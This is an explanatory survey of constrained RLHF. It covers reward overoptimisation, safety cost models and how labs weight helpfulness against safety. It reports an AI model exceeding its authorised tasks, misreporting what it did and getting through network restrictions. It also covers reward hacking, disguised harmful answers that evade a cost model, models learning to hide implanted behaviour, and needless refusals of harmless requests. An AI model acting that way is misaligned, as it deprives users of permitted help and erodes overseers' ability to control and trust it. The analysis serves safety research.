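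GDPO's conditioned reward comes closest to having its own threshold. In its general form, it gives one reward only if another reaches a minimum score t, so a developer could reward helpfulness only in responses that are safe enough. This removes the incentive to be helpful in a harmful way, but it doesn't limit how often harmful responses occur. The helpfulness reward also needs a suitable scale. If a clumsy but safe answer gets a helpfulness reward of −1 and a harmful answer gets 0, the rule favours the harmful one unless a separate safety reward makes up the difference.

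SAW allows a developer to multiply its weights by fixed priorities. λ could replace the priority for safety, but SAW and λ would then work against each other. When the rate of harm falls from 10% to 1%, SAW reduces the weight on safety relative to helpfulness by a factor of about 3.3. If the limit is 0.1%, λ has to grow by the same factor to keep the overall weight on safety from falling. It would be simpler to use SAW or the gradient method only to balance the parts of helpfulness, such as accuracy and format, and let λ alone set the weight on safety.

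DR-IRL's coefficient could multiply the combined advantage from Safe RLHF. This would change how much each prompt counts, but not the balance between reward and cost for any one prompt. The update to λ should use the unweighted costs so that the limit still applies to the average over the original prompts. Cost models could also be split by category, like DR-IRL's seven reward models. A developer could then set a stricter limit for physical harm than for insults, and each limit would have its own multiplier.

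## Can constraints stop a model from exploiting an imperfect reward?

Constraints can keep a score from rising past a chosen value, but this helps only if the developer knows the value at which the score stops reflecting quality. The technique worked in a small experiment with GPT-2 but worked less well in a later test with a learned reward model.

It addresses overoptimisation, in which training keeps raising the learned score while the quality people care about improves at first and then gets worse. Lambert distinguishes this from memorising the training data, because the policy does get better at earning the score.

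### Why a higher score can mean a worse answer

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates the problem with three possible responses. A good one and a fair one each have a probability of 49% under the reference policy, and a poor one has 2%. Their true qualities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward model gives 60% of the weight to quality and 40% to an irrelevant feature, such as a confident tone. Suppose only the poor response has this feature. The rewards are then 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64, and the exact solution to the KL-penalised problem gives these policies:

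| KL strength β | Good | Fair | Poor | Average reward | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 78% | 13% | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| 0.05 | 75% | 2% | 23% | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| 0.02 | 14% | 0% | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

The reward model correctly ranks the good response above the fair one, so training first moves probability from the fair response to the good one. The poor response has an inflated reward, but it is too rare at the start for this to matter. With a weaker KL penalty, the poor response eventually takes over.

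Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this pattern in language models at OpenAI. Having people judge responses throughout many training runs would have cost too much, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they used most of the labels to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against the proxies and used the gold model's scores to check whether the responses had really improved.

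Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The gold score followed one formula for best-of-n, which returns the highest-scoring of n responses, and another for reinforcement learning:

best-of-n: d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: d · (a − b · log d).

The constants a and b depend on the proxy. Under the first formula, quality peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Under the second, it returns to that level at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak, so the decline is slower. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

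Random noise in the proxy can't explain the decline. Suppose the proxy score equals the true score plus independent noise, and the true score and the noise follow bell curves with the same spread. Then the true score rises by half a point on average for each extra point of proxy score. For the true score to fall, the proxy's errors must be worst among the responses it scores highest, as in the three-response example.

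Larger proxy reward models and more labels raised the policy's peak quality. A larger policy gained less from training, but its quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence as a smaller one's. The KL penalty had roughly the same effect as stopping early. It kept the policy closer to where it started but did not improve its quality at any given KL divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that this result about the penalty may depend on their training settings.

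The decline also occurs without reinforcement learning. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied it in DPO and similar methods. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), quality in these methods falls as the policy moves further from its starting point, sometimes before the first pass through the data is finished.

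### Train up to the target and no further

Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, constrain the rewards themselves. Beyond a certain value, which they call the proxy point, a higher score starts to mean lower quality. In the three-response example, the proxy point is an average reward of about 0.53. Their method finds each reward's proxy point and uses it as a target.

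They compare several ways of turning the targets into constraints:

| Method | Main objective | Constraint on each reward |
|---|---|---|
| µ-PPO | Stay close to the reference policy | At least the target |
| All-PPO | Maximise the weighted rewards, with a limit on KL | At most the target |
| ξ-PPO | Stay close to the reference policy | Exactly the target |

A further method, PPO-SAT, penalises the squared distance from each target, but the developer has to choose the weights on these penalties in advance.

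Making closeness the main objective reverses the usual arrangement, in which the reward is the objective and the KL divergence a deduction. With a single reward, however, the two lead to the same family of policies. The policy closest to the reference policy with a given average reward has the form

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(µ · r(x, y)),

which is the usual exact solution with β = 1/µ. A target of 0.53 in the example is therefore another way of choosing β ≈ 0.09. With several rewards, each has its own µ, so the targets determine both the ratio between the rewards and the strength of the KL penalty.

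The "at least" version has multipliers of zero or more. If a reward is above its target, its multiplier can fall to zero, and training then stops optimizing for that reward. But the reward may keep rising if it is correlated with another one. Pushing it back down takes a negative multiplier, which turns the reward into a penalty, so the "exactly" version needs multipliers of either sign.

Suppose two scores are jointly normal under the reference policy, each with a standard deviation of 1, and have a correlation of 0.5. The targets are to raise the first score's average by 0.5 and the second's by 0.1. A multiplier of 0.5 on the first score alone meets the first target but raises the second score's average by 0.25 instead of 0.1. Meeting both targets requires multipliers of 0.6 on the first score and −0.2 on the second.

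Unlimited multipliers made training unstable, so Moskovitz and colleagues pass each one through a function f that bounds it. The "at least" version uses a sigmoid, with values between 0 and 1, and the "exactly" version uses tanh, with values between −1 and 1. With two rewards, the policy update follows

(2 − f(µ₁) − f(µ₂)) · A₀ + f(µ₁) · A₁ + f(µ₂) · A₂,

where A₀ is the advantage for staying close to the reference policy, and A₁ and A₂ are the advantages for the rewards. The three weights always add up to 2. In the bell-curve example they would be 1.43 for closeness, 0.86 for the first reward and −0.29 for the second, which preserves the ratios of 0.6 and −0.2. If both targets are out of reach, both multipliers approach 1 and the weight on closeness approaches zero. Training then maximises the rewards with almost no KL penalty, which is how overoptimisation happens in the first place.

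### The GPT-2 experiment

Moskovitz and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write the next line of everyday conversations from the DailyDialog dataset. They used two rewards, neither of which was a model of human preferences. One was METEOR, which measures how closely the line matches the wording of the real reply. The other came from a classifier that checks whether the line has the same intent as the real reply, such as asking a question or giving information.

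The "true" measure was also automatic, averaging three measures of overlap with the real reply and three of how varied the text was. Moskovitz and colleagues chose it because it rose and then fell as each reward increased, and they state that they did not intend it to represent human preferences. The experiment can therefore show whether constraints help once overoptimisation occurs, but not how common it is.

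To find the proxy points, they trained policies to maximise one reward at a time, without a KL penalty. They then fitted a surface to the results to predict the true measure from both rewards together. The surface peaked at a METEOR score of 0.23 and an intent score of 0.48. These values differed from the proxy points found for each reward separately, because the rewards are correlated. Using the joint values as targets also gave better results in training.

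The main comparison used five random seeds per method. The "at least" and "exactly" versions both scored higher on the true measure than ordinary PPO, and the "exactly" version scored slightly higher than the "at least" version by the end. This may be because the "at least" version let the intent score rise past its target. PPO used the best fixed weights from ten trial runs. Finding the proxy points also took ten runs, so both approaches had a similar budget.

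The "at most" version kept the rewards below their targets but performed worse than the other two. Its multipliers oscillated more because its objective pushes the rewards up while its constraints push them down.

Moving the targets 10% in either direction reduced performance. Lower targets were easier to reach, so training could shift to closeness sooner. Quality rose faster at first but levelled off at a lower value. With higher targets, training put too little weight on closeness and raised the rewards past the point where they were useful.

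The "exactly" version also held up better than PPO when training ran three times as long. This matters because fixed weights that work for one length of training may be wrong for another. But the test used only three seeds, and one constrained run became unstable after about twice the normal training time.

The sample conversations show how small this experiment was. In one, a patient has a sore throat, a headache and a weak body, and the doctor has just proposed an examination. The "exactly" version replies by asking about a fever, then answers its own question with "No". This reply scored the highest of the six methods. PPO's lower-scoring reply asks what the matter is and complains that the patient is always busy.

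Comparing the constrained methods with PPO stopped at its best checkpoint would help show what the constraints add, since early stopping also relies on the true measure. Moskovitz and colleagues argue that early stopping works poorly with several rewards because each peaks at a different time. This is plausible, and the shift in the joint proxy point supports it.

### Finding the targets in one run

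Using ten training runs to find the targets would take a lot of compute for a large model. Moskovitz and colleagues therefore also tried to find them during a single run, using the Nelder-Mead method, which searches for a maximum without gradients.

With two rewards, the search starts with three pairs of targets, which form a triangle. Training moves the policy to each pair in turn, and the result is scored on the true measure. The method then replaces the worst pair by reflecting it through the midpoint of the other two. For example, if the pairs are (0.44, 0.20), (0.46, 0.22) and (0.48, 0.21) and the first is the worst, the next pair is (0.50, 0.23). If the new pair is better than all the others, the search goes further in the same direction. If it is worse, the triangle shrinks.

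The triangle had to start near the untrained policy's scores, because a random start often produced targets that the policy couldn't reach together. Each pair of targets could use at most an eighth of the run. The search took about 20 hours on one GPU, compared with 8 to 10 hours for an ordinary run. It reached strong performance with far less total training than the methods that needed ten runs first.

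The search sometimes settled on a local maximum. Moskovitz and colleagues acknowledge that the range of reachable targets was also small, so the first triangle may already have contained a good pair. In a test with a third reward, the search again beat PPO with about a third of the training steps. The added reward was BLEU, which is also one of the six parts of the true measure. Unless the researchers changed that measure for the test, training partly optimised the measure used to evaluate it.

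The main weakness of the approach is that it needs some access to the true measure. The surface used 20 evaluations per run, or about 200 over ten runs, though its shape was similar with only five per run. GPT-2's automatic measure took almost no computation, but for a chatbot, people would have to judge a new set of responses for every evaluation.

### A later test with a learned reward model

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, reran the "exactly" version as a baseline for their own method. They used Alpaca-7B as the policy and a learned reward model, which makes their setting closer to ordinary RLHF. As in the experiments by Gao and colleagues, a larger gold model stood in for people, here with 8 billion parameters. The three proxy models had between 774 million and 2.7 billion.

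Dai, Chen and colleagues located the proxy point in several runs and chose the most cautious value as the target. The constraint kept the proxy reward near this target, but the gold reward kept changing and response length varied unpredictably. They conclude that a threshold on the proxy reward may not be enough to show when overoptimisation begins.

The three-response example shows how this can happen. A policy that gives the fair response 39% of the time and the poor one 61% also has an average reward of 0.53, but its quality is 0.48 instead of 0.82. The objective of staying close to the reference policy should rule this policy out, because it never gives the good response. In practice, training never solves the problem exactly, so the model can drift among many policies with the same average reward.

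This test differed from the original experiment in several ways. It used only one reward, so it didn't test how well the method balances several. The researchers also replaced tanh with a cut-off at −1 and 1, because tanh made the multiplier respond too slowly in their shorter runs. And they had less reason to tune a baseline than to tune their own method. Even so, the test gives reason not to assume that the GPT-2 result carries over to larger models.

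Their own method limits the kinds of responses the policy can explore instead of limiting the reward. The reward model also learns to predict the next token in its training data. If the policy chooses a token with a probability below 1 in 10,000 under this model, the method assigns that choice a very low value. This is meant to keep the policy's responses similar to text the reward model was trained on.

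Evidence for this comes from an ordinary PPO run. The proxy and gold models ranked pairs of responses the same way 75.9% of the time when the responses were made up of familiar tokens, but only 58.1% of the time, not far above chance, when they contained unfamiliar ones. Responses with unfamiliar tokens became more common as training went on. With the new method, the proxy and gold rewards rose together at all three proxy sizes.

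In a separate test with GPT-4o as the judge, PPO's Elo score rose from 1178 to 1182 halfway through training and then fell to 1164, while the new method's score reached 1254. That test did not include constrained PPO.

### Harm that the cost model misses

A cost model is also imperfect, so a policy could learn to satisfy it without becoming safe. The multiplier gives some protection because it falls once the average cost is below the limit, which weakens the pressure to lower the cost further. But the policy still gets a higher reward for responses that score as both helpful and safe, and these include harmful responses that the cost model misses.

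Take the earlier example with a refusal, a careful answer and a harmful answer, and add a disguised one. It is as harmful and as rewarding as the harmful answer, with a reward of 2, but the cost model gives it −1, the same as the careful answer. The disguised answer starts at 1% and the others at 33% each. With a limit of 0 on the average cost, the best policies are:

| KL strength β | Refusal | Careful | Harmful | Disguised |
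|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 43% | 31% | 4% |
| 0.1 | 0% | 0% | 25% | 75% |

Both policies have an average cost of exactly zero, but nearly every response is harmful under the weaker KL penalty. A per-response constraint wouldn't help, because the disguised answer passes it. Real training stops well short of the optimum, so the effect should be less extreme.

Direct evidence that policies learn to do this is hard to find. It doesn't seem to have been widespread in Safe RLHF, since people judged few of the final model's responses harmful. However, each round's new cost model could have corrected gaps that the previous policy had exploited.

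The comparison of RePO with other methods is more worrying. Safe RLHF did better than SACPO, which trains without a cost model, when the cost model scored the responses, but worse when GPT-4 judged them. One would expect this kind of reversal if Safe RLHF had partly learned to exploit errors in its cost model. But GPT-4 judged different prompts and makes its own mistakes, so other explanations are possible.

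The false alarms that Pandit and colleagues found suggest how a policy might exploit the cost model. If the model assigns high costs to alarming words, a policy could lower its cost by describing harmful acts in neutral language. These errors show that the score is vulnerable, but they don't show that any policy has learned to exploit it.

Some evaluations couldn't detect exploitation. For example, Chittepu and colleagues plot HC-RLHF's test responses by reward and cost, as scored by models they trained themselves. A harmful response that the cost model misses would look safe on this plot. A better test would adapt the experiment by Gao and colleagues to measure harm, with people or a separate gold model judging responses at regular intervals as the cost score falls.

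The most obvious remedy is to retrain the reward model on fresh labels. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) studied repeated retraining, and Wang and colleagues say this slowed overoptimisation, with smaller gains in each round. They also describe a study in which reward models that reason before scoring did better on validation tests, but the advantage shrank and often reversed when a policy trained against them. High accuracy on a fixed test set therefore doesn't guarantee that a cost model will stay reliable when a policy trains against it. Penalising the violations that an overseer detects can also teach a model to conceal them. In some experiments that Wang and colleagues describe, safety training helped models hide deliberately implanted behaviour.

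The concept of a proxy point also applies to the cost threshold. If lowering the average cost from 0 to −5 makes responses safer, but lowering it to −10 only removes alarming words, then −10 is the worse limit, although it looks stricter. Finding the proxy point would require people to judge how harmful the responses are at several thresholds.

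## How do developers of large models combine safety and helpfulness rewards?

Meta and OpenAI have each published two schemes for combining safety and helpfulness rewards in large models. One scheme switches between the two scores, one adds them, one uses safety as a gate, and one multiplies them. None uses a Lagrange multiplier. The newest dates from August 2025, so the schemes don't show how either company trains its current models.

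*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) reports that Anthropic, in its system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, described preferring responses that follow policy and are more helpful. The available description gives no formula, and this preference ranks responses without explicitly combining separate scores for helpfulness and harm.

One of the prompts that Yuan and colleagues discuss is useful for comparing the schemes. It asks for the battery, wiring and current needed to set off a small pyrotechnic charge from a distance, which could interest a fireworks technician or a bomb-maker. Suppose a model can respond in three ways, with these invented scores between 0 and 1:

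| Response | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Curt refusal | 0.10 | 0.98 |
| Careful answer (safety standards, no figures) | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Detailed answer (a complete circuit) | 0.90 | 0.05 |

### Switching between two scores

Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness (R_h) and safety (R_s) for its Llama 2 chat models, which had up to 70 billion parameters. It also tagged prompts that might draw out unsafe responses. *Llama 2* (2023) gives the combined reward as

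R = R_s if the prompt is tagged or R_s < 0.15, and R = R_h otherwise.

If the pyrotechnics prompt has no tag, the careful answer gets a reward of 0.50 and the refusal gets 0.10. The detailed answer gets 0.05 because its safety score is below the cut-off. If the prompt has a tag, helpfulness doesn't affect the reward. The refusal then gets 0.98 and the careful answer 0.95, so training favours the refusal.

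The cut-off is a weak safeguard on its own, so the scheme depends heavily on tagging the right prompts. On Meta's safety test data, 89% of the responses the cut-off flagged were unsafe, but it missed 45% of the unsafe ones. On an untagged prompt, the missed responses would earn their full helpfulness score.

Before running PPO, Meta converted the scores to log-odds, standardised them and subtracted a KL penalty. The conversion enlarges the jump in reward at the cut-off. If the detailed answer's safety score rises from 0.14 to 0.16, its reward goes from 0.14 to 0.90, or from −1.8 to +2.2 in log-odds.

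The separate safety reward model was only modestly more accurate than the helpfulness model on the safety test set. It agreed with annotators on 64.5% of pairs, compared with 62.8% for the helpfulness model. Where annotators considered one response significantly better, the figures were 94.3% and 89.9%.

### Adding up written rules

OpenAI's rule-based rewards start from a reward model trained only on helpfulness. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, add a second reward based on written rules:

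R_total = R_helpful + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Nφ_N.

Each φ is a number that describes the response. Some φs are a language model's estimates of the probability that a simple statement is true, such as "the response contains an apology" or "the response is judgmental". Others group several statements into classes, from "ideal" to "disallowed".

The rules depend on whether a written policy calls for a firm refusal, a gentler refusal (for example, when someone mentions self-harm) or a full answer to the request. When the policy calls for a full answer, the rules penalise refusing, so the same scheme discourages both harmful answers and needless refusals.

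Suppose the policy calls for a firm refusal to the pyrotechnics prompt. The ideal response is then short, so the curt refusal is ideal, the careful answer acceptable but too long, and the detailed answer disallowed. In one experiment, Mu and colleagues gave these classes weights of 1, 1/3 and −1. If the helpfulness model's raw rewards are 0, 1 and 2, the totals are:

| Response | Original weights | Weights × 3 | Weights × 10 |
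|---|---|---|---|
| Curt refusal | 1.00 | 3.00 | 10.00 |
| Careful answer | 1.33 | 2.00 | 4.33 |
| Detailed answer | 1.00 | −1.00 | −8.00 |

With the original weights, the detailed answer ties with the refusal. The main version of the method avoids this by fitting the weights to example responses that the rules have already ranked. For each pair, the loss is

max(0, 1 + R_total(worse response) − R_total(better response)),

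which is zero once the better response leads by at least one point. In the example, tripling the weights achieves this for every pair. There are so few weights that fitting them takes a couple of minutes on a laptop. Mu and colleagues also tested the hand-set weights, both as they were and multiplied by ten. These generally caused more needless refusals than fitted weights, though they could also make the model safer.

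This is still fixed weighting, because the weights don't change during reinforcement learning. Fitting them puts most of the examples in the right order, but it doesn't control how often the trained policy breaks a rule. An unusually high helpfulness reward could still outweigh the penalty for breaking one.

Mu and colleagues tried having people label responses according to the rules and training the reward model on those labels. Their first model refused every harmless prompt in their test. Only a third of the training examples for harmless prompts had included a refusal as a bad response, and this imbalance caused the excessive refusals even though safety data made up just 1% of the reward model's training set. Applying the rules directly avoids the problem because any needless refusal that the policy produces in training gets a penalty.

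The model trained on the corrected human data gave no unsafe responses in a human evaluation, but it refused many more harmless requests than the rule-based model. The rule-based model avoided unsafe content in 97.3% of cases, compared with 93.6% for a model trained only to be helpful. These models were comparable in size to GPT-4, much larger than the models in most experiments with Lagrange multipliers. But the evaluators were members of the research team, and the method needs a capable grader. The largest grader judged 93.6% of the statements correctly and the smallest 43.8%.

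### Passing every judge or earning nothing

Meta's constrained generative policy optimisation (CGPO), described in *The Perfect Blend* (Xu, Helenowski and colleagues, 2024), is closer to a per-response constraint because it requires every response to pass a set of judges. Some judges are programs that check a mathematical answer or run code. Others are language models that check for safety violations, factual errors or needless refusals.

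The reward model first compares a response y with a baseline response y₀ to the same prompt. The reward is

R = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y₀)) if y passes every judge, and R = 0 otherwise.

The sigmoid gives the estimated probability that y is better than the baseline, which makes rewards comparable across prompts. If the careful answer is as good as the baseline, its reward is 0.50. If the detailed answer's raw score is 2.2 points higher, its reward is 0.90 if it passes the safety judge and zero if it fails. Any response that passes has a reward above zero, so at this stage it ranks above every response that fails.

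One version of CGPO then multiplies the reward by

max(1 − log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) / KL_max, 0).

A response loses half its reward when this log-ratio reaches half of KL_max, and all of it at KL_max. The policy update subtracts the batch's average reward, so failed responses become less likely whenever others earn a reward. If every response fails, all rewards are zero and the policy learns nothing from that batch.

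Xu and colleagues don't learn a multiplier alongside the policy because, they say, it takes too much tuning. They prove that the share of failing responses shrinks towards zero as training continues, under assumptions including that some optimal policy passes every judge. As with the cost models discussed earlier, the guarantee covers what the judges detect, which may differ from actual harm.

CGPO also sorts prompts into tasks, each with its own reward model, judges and KL limit. Xu and colleagues argue that a single mixture of rewards can't suit every prompt. Weighting helpfulness at 90% and harmlessness at 10%, for example, may work for ordinary questions but produce risky answers to dangerous ones. But sorting is a weakness when requests are ambiguous. A prompt classed as harmful goes to the safety judge, while the judges for general chat check for factual errors and needless refusals.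 If the pyrotechnics prompt is classed as general chat, the detailed answer could receive a reward of 0.90 and the careful one 0.

The experiments used a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. PPO's scores on two coding benchmarks dropped sharply partway through training, while CGPO's kept improving. This suggests that judges can detect some of the reward exploitation described in the previous section, at least where a program can check the answer.

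### Multiplying helpfulness by safety

OpenAI adopted safe-completions for GPT-5 in August 2025. Its earlier reasoning model o3 had learned mainly when to refuse, and whether it refused depended on how a request sounded. It supplied the full circuit when Yuan and colleagues phrased the pyrotechnics question as a technical exercise, but refused when they asked for the same information more bluntly.

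Safe-completion training scores the response instead of the user's apparent intent. For safety-related prompts, the reward is

r = h · s,

where h is helpfulness and s is compliance with OpenAI's policy, both from 0 to 1. A clear or severe violation gets s = 0, and a milder one gets a value in between. In the example, the careful answer earns 0.475, the refusal 0.098 and the detailed answer 0.045.

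The careful answer scores well partly because h includes indirect helpfulness. A response can earn a high score by doing what the user asked, or by explaining a refusal and offering useful alternatives. In its published answer to the pyrotechnics question, GPT-5 declines to give figures, recommends the manufacturer's data and certified equipment, and offers to draft a checklist for suppliers. Under the 2024 rules for firm refusals, a response this long would have lost points for style.

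Before reinforcement learning, OpenAI trains the model on example answers of three kinds: a direct answer, a high-level answer without operational detail, and a refusal with alternatives. A reasoning model writes these answers given the policy, but the training examples leave the policy out, so the new model has to learn to apply it without seeing it. The policy on wrongdoing is now based on whether a response would make harm materially easier. Intent still matters in extreme cases. If a user says he wants to blow up a building, the model should refuse to give even general information.

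OpenAI's paper gives the formula, but its method section doesn't specify the reinforcement learning algorithm or how much a given violation lowers the safety score. The size of that reduction matters because multiplying the helpfulness and safety scores doesn't strictly enforce the policy. If the detailed answer were a borderline violation with s = 0.6, its reward would be 0.54, higher than the careful answer's. The formula rules out harmful answers only if the safety model gives them scores close to zero.

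The best evidence for the scheme comes from comparing two versions of a smaller reasoning model that differed only in their safety training. On 2,000 real prompts about illicit behaviour, human reviewers judged 90% of the safe-completion model's responses safe, compared with 87% for the version trained to refuse. They found the safe-completion model's response more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's in 30%. The share of clearly unsafe responses was a third lower for the safe-completion model. The reviewers didn't see OpenAI's policy, so these results don't depend on the policy being right.

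The automated results need more caution. A bare refusal gets the lowest mark on the 1-to-4 helpfulness scale, so replacing refusals with advice raises the score almost by definition. The score rose by more than one point on malicious prompts. Safety got slightly worse on malicious prompts about wrongdoing, though Yuan and colleagues think the additional failures were mild.

They also compared GPT-5 with o3 on 620 prompts related to biological risks. Among the unsafe responses, 14.7% of GPT-5's could cause moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. GPT-5 was also a newer and more capable model, so safe-completion training can't explain the whole difference.

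Other researchers have since tried to make refusals more useful. *ALTSTEER* (2026) keeps the line between answering and refusing but steers refusals towards explanations and constructive alternatives.

### Near the boundary

The schemes differ most when a response is hard to classify. In the table below, the detailed answer's safety score varies while its helpfulness stays at 0.90, and a judge passes responses with a safety score of at least 0.5. The last two columns use an ordinary penalty, h − λ(1 − s), with 1 − s as the cost.

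| Safety of detailed answer | Switch at 0.15 | Gate at 0.5 | Product | λ = 0.5 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.45 | −0.90 |
| 0.2 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.50 | −0.70 |
| 0.4 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.60 | −0.30 |
| 0.6 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| *Careful answer, for comparison* | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.40 |

With a switch or a gate, a tiny scoring error at the cut-off can make the worst response rank as the best, and the policy gets no extra reward for becoming safer once it is above the cut-off. With a product or a penalty, the reward changes gradually, so small errors have less effect and extra safety always increases the reward. Rule-based rewards also change gradually, because the probabilities enter the sum directly.

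When the safety and helpfulness scores are multiplied, a drop in safety lowers the reward in proportion to the response's helpfulness. A 0.1 drop lowers the reward by 0.09 for the detailed answer and 0.01 for the curt refusal, whereas an ordinary penalty with weight λ would lower it by 0.1λ for both. The product therefore acts like a penalty whose weight varies with helpfulness, but nobody sets that weight or adjusts it to meet a target.

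Most of these schemes can vary with the request. Llama 2 does this only with a binary tag. Rule-based rewards use different rules for each type of request, CGPO uses different judges for each task, and safe-completions apply a different policy to each category of harm. A Lagrange multiplier applies the same weight to every prompt unless developers set separate limits for different categories.

The multiplier has the advantage of tying training to a stated limit, because λ keeps rising while violations exceed the allowed rate. CGPO aims for no violations, but if the policy keeps failing the judges 3% of the time, the reward does not push harder against those failures. The product and the rule-based sum have no target violation rate, and neither does Llama 2, whose 0.15 cut-off applies to individual scores.

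*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* allows both minimum thresholds and chosen weights for goals that can be traded off. A developer could combine the two by including safe-completion scores among the weighted goals and setting a separate limit on severe violations.

### Constraints on an agent's actions

A chatbot's reward can usually depend on its final response, but an agent may delete a file, use a password or contact an outside service before it responds, and a harmless final message doesn't undo any of that. Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, make the same point about robots that follow spoken or written instructions, noting that a content filter can't reverse a surgical mistake. They add that errors build up over a sequence of actions and that a slow safety check can come too late.

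The same limit on violations per action allows more violations in a longer task. If each action has an independent 1% chance of exceeding the agent's authority, a task with 100 actions has a 63% chance of at least one violation. Keeping the expected number of violations in that task at 0.01 requires a rate of 0.01% per action. Tasks with many actions therefore need the sum over time in a constrained Markov decision process, which has only one term for a chatbot's response.

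OpenAI ran into this problem with GPT-6.1 Astra. In late September 2026, it shelved the model's planned October release because internal tests showed that the model didn't meet the company's standards, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). The model sometimes went beyond its authorised task without checking back, and didn't always accurately report what it had done. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model sometimes tried to use external tools or services even when this could be unsafe.

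GPT-6.1 Astra had improved at finishing difficult tasks. In an interview quoted in Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems and a co-author of the safe-completions paper, described a trade-off: a model has to stay within its limits without becoming lazy when it meets an obstacle.

In its reported statements, OpenAI doesn't say how it rewarded the model for staying within scope, whether it used a constraint in training, or what score it would have accepted for release. Digital Trends reports that the company still has to investigate the cause of the decline. This is not enough evidence to conclude that safe-completion training failed or that a Lagrange multiplier would have prevented the problem.

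Suppose, as an example of such a trade-off, that an agent has to repair a program but needs access to a server it isn't authorised to use. If it stops and asks, it earns 0.3 for partial progress. If it bypasses the restriction and finishes the job, it earns 1, or 0 if the grader notices the violation. If the grader catches a fraction d of violations, breaking the rule earns 1 − d on average, so asking earns more only if the grader catches over 70% of them.

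Developers could raise the reward for asking, much as safe-completions reward a useful refusal. If asking earned 0.6 instead of 0.3, a detection rate above 40% would be enough. But an agent that asks about everything could then earn a good score without doing much work, which is the laziness that Jain wants to avoid. Inaccurate reports also lower the detection rate if the grader relies on them, so the grader needs an independent record of the agent's actions, such as server logs.

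Training also can't replace technical barriers. In a separate incident, one of OpenAI's agents got through a gap in the company's network restrictions during a training run. OpenAI stopped the run and paused tool use by its most capable models while it investigated.

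## How much usefulness does a safety constraint cost?

Published losses in usefulness range from nothing measurable to about two-thirds of a model's score on reasoning tests. The largest losses come from fine-tuning on refusals without a constraint or a KL penalty. Much of the loss disappears when developers also train on harmless prompts or write the safety examples in the model's own style. Few of these studies set a limit on harm, so we know less about how much the constraint itself reduces usefulness.

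### The price of a stricter limit

For every threshold there is a best policy, with a certain average reward after subtracting the KL penalty. The trade-off curve plots this value against the threshold. In the earlier three-response example, with β = 1, the curve includes these points:

| Limit on average cost | λ | Refusal | Careful | Harmful | Best value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.13 | 14% | 33% | 53% | 1.27 |
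| 0 | 0.35 | 24% | 45% | 31% | 1.04 |
| −1 | 0.68 | 38% | 52% | 10% | 0.55 |
| −1.5 | 1.19 | 54% | 45% | 1% | 0.11 |

The multiplier λ is the slope of this curve, so it gives the reward gained per unit of additional average cost allowed. Allowing 0.1 more average cost raises reward over three times as much at a limit of −1.5 as at a limit of 0. Lowering the limit from 1 to 0 reduces reward by about a quarter of a point, and lowering it from 0 to −1 reduces it by about half a point. By the last step, the policy is producing fewer careful answers as well as fewer harmful ones.

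The exchange rate between cost and reward holds only for small changes, and it depends on the units of the two scoring models. In the constrained DPO experiment described earlier, λ settled near 0.4 at a limit of 0, so permitting one more point of cost would have raised the reward by roughly 0.4 points. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a response that scores 0.4 points higher wins about 60% of comparisons.

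Dai and colleagues traced a rough curve of this kind with their seven fixed weights, using win rates for helpfulness and harmlessness, as judged by GPT-4, instead of reward and cost. A better method should reach a point beyond the curve, since a developer could strike a different balance along it by changing the weight.

### Real conflicts and avoidable losses

When someone asks how to become a serial killer, a safe model has to be less helpful, as measured by a reward model. The constraint is meant to cause that loss. But a model may also refuse harmless requests or get worse at mathematics, and those losses don't make anyone safer.

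The average reward combines these losses. In the three-response example, it is 1.58 without a limit and 0.47 with a limit of −1.5, a loss of 1.11 points. The best policy that never gives the harmful answer averages 0.73, so 0.85 of the loss comes from giving up the harmful answer. The other 0.26 is avoidable and arises because the policy often refuses when it could have given the careful answer.

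Over-refusal tests use only harmless prompts, so every refusal is an avoidable loss of usefulness. In Kim and colleagues' test, the Safe RLHF model refused only about 3% of the harmless XSTest prompts, so a safety constraint need not cause much over-refusal.

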